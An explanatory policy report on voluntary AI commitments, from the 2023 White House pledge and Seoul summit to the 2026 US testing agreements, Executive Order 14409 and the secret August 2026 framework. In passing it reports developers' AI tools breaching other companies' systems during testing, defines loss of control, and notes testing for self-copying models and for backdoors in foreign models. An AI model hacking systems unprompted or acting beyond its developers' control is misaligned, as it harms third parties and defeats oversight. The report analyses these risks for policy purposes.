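# How far voluntary AI commitments between governments and developers should extend beyond national security risks

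## What is a voluntary AI commitment, and which risks count as national security risks?

Since 2023, governments have asked the companies that build the most capable AI systems to accept duties that no law places on them. Most of the requests concern whether a company tests a new model before release, who else gets to test it, and how much the company tells the government about the results. Many of the largest developers have agreed. The dispute is over which harms the requests should cover.

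Before a US company releases a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, the government may ask to test how well it can break into computer networks. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, Reuters, 2026) reports that the Trump administration settled the details of such voluntary tests in August 2026, days after the developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems. No comparable federal request covers the model's effects on a teenager who talks to it every night, or on people whose work it can do. Yet candidates from both parties campaigned on those worries that autumn. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, utility bills that voters link to data centers, and the safety of children who use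 chatbots.

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company to act in a way a government has asked for, with no legal penalty for breaking it. A safety policy that a company writes for its own reasons does not count, however strict it is. Because there is no penalty, a company can decline to sign, sign and change nothing, do only part of what it promised, or do it in a way that outsiders cannot check, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Even a willing company may struggle to keep a promise that depends on suppliers and competitors also acting. The paper also describes advantages of voluntary commitments: companies can try different methods, pursue goals other than limiting their legal risk, and follow one practice across countries whose laws differ.

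### Four forms of commitment

The most visible form of voluntary commitment is a public pledge that company leaders sign, often at the White House or an international summit, and the government publishes. Seven companies signed the first US pledge in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models, protect them from theft and report on their limits. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Six companies signed a newer pledge, the accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

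A company that breaks a public pledge mainly risks its reputation, since anyone can cite the published text against it. Even if the pledge carries no penalty, a company that advertises it and then ignores it may also face a legal claim that it deceived its customers. With such claims in mind, WilmerHale's lawyers tell clients to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that each one matches what the company is telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

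A testing agreement is a narrower commitment between one developer and one government agency. The developer promises access to its models, usually including pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements with the US testing body, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers want to measure a model's knowledge of subjects such as nerve agents, which is hard to do if it refuses to discuss them.

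CAISI cannot fine a developer that stops cooperating or block its releases. The developer would lose the testers' findings and some goodwill with a government that is also a large customer. The government's roles as tester and customer could become harder to separate, because NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI systems when federal agencies buy them.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Commerce Department with no general power to regulate AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, complaining in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In 2026 it became the Center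 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second change was smaller than the new name suggests, since the mission on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly word for word the one Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". This report uses the name CAISI because it appears in the agreements of May 2026.

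The center's independence from the White House is less clear. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that gives the center an unreleased model with its safeguards off has reason to care who sees the results.

The third form is a framework that a president sets up by executive order and developers choose whether to join. The main example is Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. This procedure applies only to a "covered frontier model", meaning a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified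 threshold. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

The arrangement is only partly voluntary. A developer can decline to hand over its model but not to be labeled, and the NSA does not have to tell it about the assessment. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can neither see nor contest the NSA's benchmark. Refusing to hand over a model carries no penalty, and the order authorizes no licensing or pre-clearance. The pressure to cooperate comes from the possibility of further regulation. The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

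Finally, some codes help a company show that it complies with a law. The leading example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign promise specific steps on transparency, copyright and safety. The underlying duties come from the EU's AI Act and apply to companies whether or not they sign. A signatory that abandons the code must therefore prove its compliance another way, and if it fails, it faces fines under the Act.

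The possibility of legislation backs the American forms of commitment, but it works as a threat only if companies believe a law could pass. In September 2026 they had little reason to believe that. Duball described a president who opposed federal legislation and a Congress at an impasse, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterms, and WilmerHale now expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January 2027. Breaking a commitment may therefore have more serious consequences by spring than it would have had in September.

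### What "national security risk" means

The main US texts give examples of national security risks rather than a formal definition. Most of the examples involve cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This report calls cyberattack and CBRN risks the "security core".

The list of named risks has narrowed over time. In the 2023 pledge, companies agreed to probe their models for misuse, "societal risks" and national security concerns, and Wang and colleagues read that promise as covering all four CBRN threats. CAISI's mission statement lists "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" as the center's focus. It doesn't name radiological or nuclear weapons, though "such as" leaves room for them. Executive Order 14409 sets its threshold by cyber capability alone.

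The word "demonstrable" matters in CAISI's version because testers can check for these risks directly. They can have a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in. They can also ask it about a pathogen and have a biologist judge whether the answers would help someone make a weapon. Such tests have already changed what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, records that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

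The core covers only some of what malicious people might do with AI. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under malicious use, they list fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Those crimes are outside the core, even though their victims are well documented. The risks in the core seem to differ in two ways: a single successful attack could do damage on a much larger scale, and defending against such attacks was the state's job long before AI.

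In CAISI's mission, "national security" also covers risks from foreign rivals. The center examines foreign models for hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence, and it has assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. This work requires no commitment from American developers, or from a Chinese company that has published its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

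Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developer's intentions in ways people cannot readily stop or correct. Whether it counts as a national security risk is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction because it needs no attacker. CAISI's mission statement does not name it, and the executive order's cyber threshold does not cover it. The September 2026 accord does cover it, since the companies' internal controls are to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

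The breaches that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 show why it is hard to separate national security risks from other risks. A model that hacks into someone else's server while its developer is testing it is both a cyber problem and a control problem. A test of hacking skill measures only what the model could do if it tried, so a separate test is needed to find out whether it would try without instructions. People disagree about whether a commitment covering uninstructed hacking belongs under national security.

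### The domains usually left out

Six groups of harm come up again and again in public argument about AI and seldom appear in the security agreements.

| Domain | Harm at issue | Where it has come up |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety and mental health | Chatbots that expose minors to sexual or dangerous material, or deepen a user's distress | 2023 White House pledge; 2026 midterm campaigns |
| Jobs | Lost work, lower pay, fewer openings for beginners | Bengio and colleagues; 2026 midterm campaigns |
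| Bias and privacy | Unfair treatment by automated decisions; exposure of personal data | 2023 White House pledge |
| Elections and synthetic media | Forged video or audio; mass-produced persuasion | 2023 White House pledge, through watermarking; Bengio and colleagues |
| Copyright | Training on protected work without permission or payment | European code of practice |
| Energy costs | Higher electricity bills that voters link to data centers | 2026 midterm campaigns |

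These domains have little in common except that they fall outside the core. Some are close to it. For example, CAISI's interest in malign foreign influence might well extend to a model that made a forged video of a candidate if a foreign government spread the video, but it would not if a domestic campaign did. Others, most plainly the effect on jobs, are far from anything a tester could find by examining a single model.

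Experts also draw the boundary differently from the US government. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 International AI Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept effects on labor markets and human autonomy. They therefore count some risks as frontier AI risks that are not national security risks.

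Other commitments and laws cover some harms that the security agreements leave out. The White House obtained separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse in 2024, and state legislatures have been passing laws on chatbots and automated decisions.

### Widening, deepening and making binding

Calls for governments to ask more of AI companies can mean three different things. Suppose a developer has agreed to let CAISI test its models for help with biological weapons. The government could widen the agreement to a new kind of harm by asking the developer to let testers also examine how the model talks to a suicidal teenager. It could deepen the agreement, making the duty stricter for a harm already covered, by asking for a longer testing period or an outside auditor to check the developer's own results. Or Congress could make the existing duty binding, without changing its subject, by forbidding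 the release of any model that has not gone through the biological test.

People often argue for binding rules as though that also made the case for covering more risks, or the reverse. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, responded to the September accord by saying that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harms of AI. His argument is about how binding the rules should be. Someone could agree with him and still want the law to cover only weapons and hacking, while someone else could want commitments on many subjects and be content for all of them to be voluntary.

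The three can also move in opposite directions. The 2023 pledge covered many harms but was vague about them. It committed companies to "protecting children" and "advancing privacy" without stating what would count as having done so, and Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria before they could score any company. The testing agreements of 2026 cover far fewer harms, but they give government evaluators access to the model itself. Washington may therefore have abandoned most of the harms it once named and, at the same time, finally become serious about a few of them.

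This report is about which harms beyond national security risks, if any, governments should ask developers to address through voluntary commitments. The answer depends partly on how much a commitment requires and whether it has legal force, because a government that cannot get a firm promise about a new harm may do better to legislate on it or leave it alone.

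## What did the commitments of 2023 and 2024 cover?

The White House grouped the eight commitments in its 2023 pledge under safety, security and trust. Weapons and hacking appear mostly under safety and security. Privacy, children and fake media come under trust, where the wording is mostly looser.

### The eight White House commitments

The first commitment was to red-team new models, which means attacking or misusing them on purpose to find their dangers. Companies agreed to do this for every major public release, using both their own staff and outside experts. The White House text lists what testers should look for: help with biological, chemical or radiological (but not nuclear) weapons, hacking ability, the use of tools to control physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". Companies therefore promised the same kind of testing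 for discrimination as for weapons risks.

The second commitment was to share information. Signatories were to set up or join a forum where they could agree on standards and warn each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and new ways of getting around safeguards. The commitment applies to almost any risk, though its examples mostly concern security.

The third and fourth commitments protect the models themselves. Companies agreed to guard the weights of unreleased models as closely as their most valuable trade secrets, by limiting access to staff who need it and watching for insiders who might leak the weights. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through prizes or existing bug bounty programs.

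The fifth, on synthetic media, is the most detailed promise outside security. Companies would build watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from) into the audio and images their systems produce, and offer a tool for checking whether a file came from those systems. The mark had to identify the service or model but not the user. The promise did not cover text, or images and audio that nobody would mistake for reality.

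Under the sixth commitment, companies would publish a report on each significant new model. Each report would describe the safety tests, the model's limitations, the uses it was and wasn't fit for, and its effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias". A company could hold back findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

The seventh commitment, on research into the risks AI poses to society, contains the vague promises on privacy and children. Companies only "commit generally" to them. The eighth is about the benefits of AI rather than its harms. Signatories would support the use of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, and would back training for students and workers, which is the closest the pledge came to addressing AI's effect on jobs.

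The government described the seventh commitment in stronger terms than the text the companies signed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet, mentions the dangers of bias and lost privacy and says the companies committed to "rolling out AI that mitigates them". In the signed text, the companies promised to prioritize research and to work on managing the risks. Someone who read only the fact sheet would have expected a fairer product, but the companies had mostly promised research and effort.

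### Who signed, and for which models

The first seven signatories, in July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight that followed in September were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple came last, after launching Apple Intelligence. The later signatories were a mixed group, and some promises fitted them badly. Wang and colleagues give the example of securing model weights, which means little for a company that hardly develops models.

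Between the first two rounds, the White House changed which models the commitments covered. In July, any commitment that mentioned particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, such commitments applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. If IBM, a newcomer, had built a model better than anything it had made before but weaker than GPT-4, the September definition would have required red-teaming before release, while the July definition would not.

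The September text also added qualifiers. Companies would attend to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a maker of image software would not have to test whether its product could help users with pathogens. That seems sensible, although each company would decide for itself which risks were relevant.

Neither definition covered models already on the market. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, had objected that July to the term "frontier model" because it "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes the remark. His objection has little force for weapons, where the danger grows with capability, but much more for bias, because a weak old model that screens job applicants can discriminate as much as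 a strong new one.

### The G7 and Canadian codes

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which went further than the White House commitments in nearly every area. The code contains eleven actions, and parts of it follow the American text almost word for word. Inflection AI, one of the first companies to sign the White House commitments, welcomed the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, saying it built on the July commitments and extended them beyond the United States.

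The G7 governments added nuclear weapons to the list of risks to test for, along with models that train other models, interference with critical infrastructure, disinformation and threats to human rights. Privacy had been only a research topic in the White House commitments. The G7 governments said developers should discuss threats to personal data in their public reports, and could use training methods and tests to stop a model from divulging confidential information. They also addressed copyright and the climate impact of AI, but called only for "appropriate safeguards" for the first and research on the second. Protecting children remained a research priority, as it had been in the White House commitments.

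The G7 accepted weaker commitments in exchange for breadth. The governments "call on" organizations to follow the code, and phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" qualify the duties. The text does not list any companies that accepted it. The governments promised only to develop proposals for monitoring.

Canada took a different approach in the voluntary code its industry minister launched on 27 September 2023, effective immediately (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct*, 2023). The code treats generative AI much like any other product that might hurt or mislead its users (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). It does not mention CBRN weapons. Its cybersecurity measures cover attacks on the AI system, such as data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), but not attacks carried out with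 the system's help.

The Canadian code is more specific about bias than the White House pledge. Developers must check their training data for bias and test for biased output before release. If the system is available to the public, they must also commission outside audits, describe the types of data they trained it on, and provide a free way to detect content the system generates, starting with audio and images. Companies that operate a system must label it clearly if users could mistake it for a person.

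But few frontier AI companies signed. The code had 14 signatories in early November 2023, according to a printout of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023). The list has since grown to 46 and includes Cohere, IBM, Mastercard, BlackBerry and several research institutes, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

As originally worded, the code applied "in advance of binding regulation" under a bill then before Parliament. The bill died when Parliament closed ahead of the 2025 election, as the law firm MLT Aikins explains in *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. The current version does not mention the bill.

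### Bletchley and the turn to severe risks

The focus on severe risks began in September 2023, while the White House was still collecting signatures for its broad pledge. The British government was preparing the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* set out two subjects for the summit, misuse (such as biological attacks and cyberattacks) and loss of control. It said that other bodies, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 process, were already working on other harms, and that the government did not mean "to minimise the wider societal risks".

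That same month, some companies began publishing their own protocols for severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These protocols describe how a company will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one by the end of 2023.

The testing arrangement from Bletchley was broader on paper than the summit's agenda. On 2 November, ten countries and the European Union met companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, against "critical national security, safety and societal risks", in the words of the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They did not list the risks or describe any tests. China, which signed the summit's general declaration,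 is not among the participants in the testing statement.

The agreement at Bletchley changed who would test frontier models. The UK government presented it as a move away from leaving their safety "solely with the companies". Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to carry out such tests. The institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for models due in 2024.

### How the Seoul commitments work

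Six months later, Britain and South Korea secured commitments from companies that kept the focus on severe risks. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, 16 developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, points out that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

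Each signatory writes its own rules and publishes them in a "safety framework focused on severe risks". The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, lays out the procedure:

1. The company sets thresholds, meaning points at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. It takes advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate, explains how it chose the thresholds and gives examples of situations that would cross them.
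2. It assesses the model before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, and monitors how close the model is to a threshold.
3. It explains in advance which safeguards it would use to keep the risk below the threshold.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company follows a process it has already written down. It continues only if it judges that the risk left after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

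Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Tests late in training show that its new model can do this. The company might teach the model to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious users, secure the weights and test again. If testers can still get usable instructions from the model, the company may not release it.

Unlike the Seoul procedure, the White House pledge let a company release a model even after finding a serious danger in it. Its signatories had promised only to look for dangers and report them. The Seoul procedure also has a weakness: the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result, so it can set a threshold its models will never reach. Publishing the frameworks is supposed to expose this, but eight of the 20 signatories had published none by late 2025, according to *Frontier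 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The companies also decide which risks are severe, because the text doesn't list them. Governments gave some guidance at the end of the summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds and mentioned help with biological and chemical weapons as an example. A company could in principle set a threshold for mass manipulation of voters, but the procedure suits weapons better. The thresholds are meant to be checkable, and it is easier to say when a model can help build a weapon than when many small unfair decisions have become intolerable.

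The 2024 Seoul commitments include all eight subjects of the 2023 White House commitments, but in a single sentence of the preamble, as "current best practices" that signatories affirm. That sentence includes watermarking and research on societal risks, but omits the White House references to bias, privacy and children. Red-teaming covered "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns" in the White House commitments, but is for "severe and novel threats" in the Seoul text.

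Not every signatory treated the deal as narrowing the range of risks. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, praised the industry's growing attention to disinformation, data security and bias. He wanted companies to give priority to the risks "most likely to create problems", which would produce quite a different list from ranking risks by severity.

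### The Chinese commitments

Only one Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed at Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of six commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that some of the language is identical to the Seoul text and that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese commitments.

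The new commitments were formally industry self-regulation, but a government ministry guides the alliance. Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations and pledge contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore had reason to read the new commitments as a sign of what might become law.

The commitments are most concrete about data and infrastructure. According to the translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), companies would encrypt operational data, control access to protect users' privacy, and run regular penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into the company's systems. They would also red-team models before release, with attention to how large models perform in fields such as medicine, finance and law. The commitments list bias, discrimination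 and "uncontrollable elements" as subjects for research, and do not mention weapons.

Companies would also set "realistic safety risk baselines", which sound like the Seoul thresholds, but the text does not specify what a company must do when a model crosses a baseline. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to boost the economy.

The Chinese text has since moved closer in focus to the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions, published a successor, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It drops the wording on bias and discrimination and the reference to "uncontrollable elements", and adds a promise to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios".

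### Coverage by type of harm

The table compares the six documents as they stood in 2023 and 2024. "Specific" means the text pairs the harm with an action that an outsider could in principle check, such as a test, a report or a technical measure. "General" means the text mentions the harm, or a category its hosts explained as including it, without such an action. For example, Bletchley gets "general" for weapons because its participants spoke of "national security" and the British agenda named biological attacks. The cyberattack row covers attacks carried out with a model's help.

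| Harm | White House | G7 | Canada | Bletchley | Seoul | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Specific | Specific | Absent | General | General | Absent |
| CBRN weapons | Specific | Specific | Absent | General | General | Absent |
| Loss of control | Specific | Specific | Absent | General | General | General |
| Bias | Specific | Specific | Specific | Absent | Absent | General |
| Privacy | General | Specific | General | Absent | Absent | Specific |
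| Synthetic media | Specific | Specific | Specific | Absent | Specific | Absent |
| Child safety | General | General | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Jobs | General | General | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Copyright | Absent | General | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Energy and environment | Absent | General | General | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *Thresholds, with a rule for stopping* | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Specific | General |

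The last row is a procedure rather than a harm, but without it the Seoul column would look nearly empty. The companies at Seoul accepted a firmer duty on fewer subjects. A signatory could follow the Seoul text fully without ever testing for bias, though it would have to tell the public in advance what would make it hold back a model, which no other document in the table requires.

The G7 code is the widest document and covers every harm in the table, but four of its ten entries are general and no company signed it. None of the six documents sets a specific duty on child safety, jobs, copyright or energy. The US government later left these subjects out of its agreements with developers, but companies had never made a promise on them that an outsider could check.

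In 2023 the leading American developers made concrete commitments on bias and synthetic media. They agreed to test their new models for discrimination, publish their findings on fairness, and watermark the images and audio their systems made. The 2024 Seoul commitments kept the watermarking promise but left out testing for bias.

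## What do the US arrangements of 2025 and 2026 cover?

Donald Trump scrapped much of his predecessor's AI policy when he returned to office in January 2025, but his officials kept the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let government scientists test their models. In May 2026 they signed up three more developers for testing. That summer they set up a separate review for models with advanced hacking abilities, and in September six companies agreed to have outsiders audit their safety controls.

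### The CAISI testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each promised the institute access to its major new models before and after release. Both also agreed to work with the institute on better tests and on ways to reduce the risks they found.

The Trump administration later renegotiated the terms. When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it said the older partnerships now reflected Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions to the center and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. NIST did not say which terms had changed. The change was most likely to the range of risks covered, since Lutnick had narrowed the center's focus.

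The newer agreements provide for tests before a model's release, assessment after it, and research on particular problems. They also allow testing in classified settings, which matters most for weapons. To find out whether a model has worked out a secret step in making a nerve agent, an evaluator needs help from someone who already knows the step, and that person can't discuss it on an open network.

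Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. A developer that signs with a standards agency in the Commerce Department can therefore expect people from elsewhere in the government to examine its model.

The agreements are meant to find dangers, and NIST also wants them to give the government a clear picture of what AI can do and how the international competition stands. Any changes to a product after a test are voluntary.

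Outsiders learn little about the results. In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on their tests of two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biological knowledge, hacking and software development. The announcement of May 2026 gives only the total of more than 40 evaluations. NIST did not name the models, list the risks it had tested for, or promise to publish anything. It also did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release, or whether any led a company to change its plans.

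### Executive Order 14409

On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order on the review of models with advanced hacking abilities, but the White House called off the ceremony at short notice. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, and that a later administration could use it as a weapon. Trump said he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. He signed a revised order, number 14409, on 2 June.

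The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the procedure described in its third section.

Officials begin by building a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA applies that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has a say in designing the procedure, but the NSA does not have to consult it about a particular model.

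A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer may give the government access under rules that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The two then choose together which "trusted partners" will receive the model early.

This early access is meant to help defenders. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. A bank that gets a powerful model early can use it to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals have a model as good. The order also invites AI companies to help run a clearinghouse that coordinates how software flaws are found and patches are distributed.

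The executive order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release "to other trusted partners". Many accounts get this timing wrong. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* describes thirty days of government access before public release, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) says companies hand over models "at least 30 days" before public release. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the timing correctly.

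The figure in the order is a maximum for the government's head start, and the order sets no date for public release. Suppose a developer wants to send a new model to a group of banks on 1 October. It would give the government access on 1 September at the earliest, and giving access only five days before the banks would also meet the terms. The public might get the model in November or never. The mistaken versions describe a minimum wait before a product can go on sale, which would be much closer to regulation.

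The order doesn't say what happens if the government finds something alarming. The developer has no duty to repair the model, delay it or warn anyone. Another clause says nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause formally addresses Sacks's objection, but it governs only what officials may do under this section of the order. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could replace the order. It is hard to tell how much Sacks influenced the final text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government is withholding a draft dated 24 May, three days after the canceled ceremony.

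As in 2023, the official summary is milder than the text of the order. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies would use it to assess their own models, but under the order itself the NSA makes the decision.

### The August 2026 framework

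The order outlined the voluntary procedure and left the details to a framework that officials were to design with developers. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials had met their 1 August deadline. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

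Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters after officials went through it with companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the meeting. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, although one of her sources said that only a handful were in the room when the framework was discussed. This partial list of attendees is the best available guide to who takes part.

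The framework reportedly applies to models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The missing definition of "national-security risk" affects which harms the review covers. The order sets a cyber threshold, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes the framework as a review of cybersecurity risks. If the framework's text does use the phrase "national security", officials could also ask about biological weapons without amending it.

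Three people told Dahlkamp and colleagues that the review exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan points out that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The government would lose little from the exclusion, because Chinese developers were unlikely to give the NSA early access anyway, and American officials can download the models after release.

The exemption is harder to defend for American open-weight developers. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so a test before release matters more than it does for a closed model, which the company can withdraw or add safeguards to later. In the exemption's favor, Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best closed ones, so few of them may have been near the cyber threshold. Some companies that make open models were unhappy because they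 feared that customers would prefer closed products that looked "government-approved".

Nolan also reports that developers should submit a model in nearly the form they plan to launch, and that officials from several agencies will examine it for up to 30 days. Officials can learn more about the actual product from a nearly finished model than from an early version, but the developer has less time to change anything. Nolan says the 30 days run "before release" but doesn't specify to whom. The framework may have changed the end point set in the order, but outsiders can't check this without the text.

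Officials will keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who uses them. According to an Axios report that Nolan quotes, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. She takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, the framework touches on the risk from internal use, which most commitments about release don't cover, even though a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. But the word might instead refer to government employees, in which case the limit would be an ordinary precaution against leaks.

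People across the political spectrum objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling", SiliconANGLE reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the administration was creating "de facto licensing" in secret, and Sacks had feared much the same in May. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it.

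On 9 September, ARI and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress both signed the letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The groups accepted that the government might need to keep some passages secret, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could hurt smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

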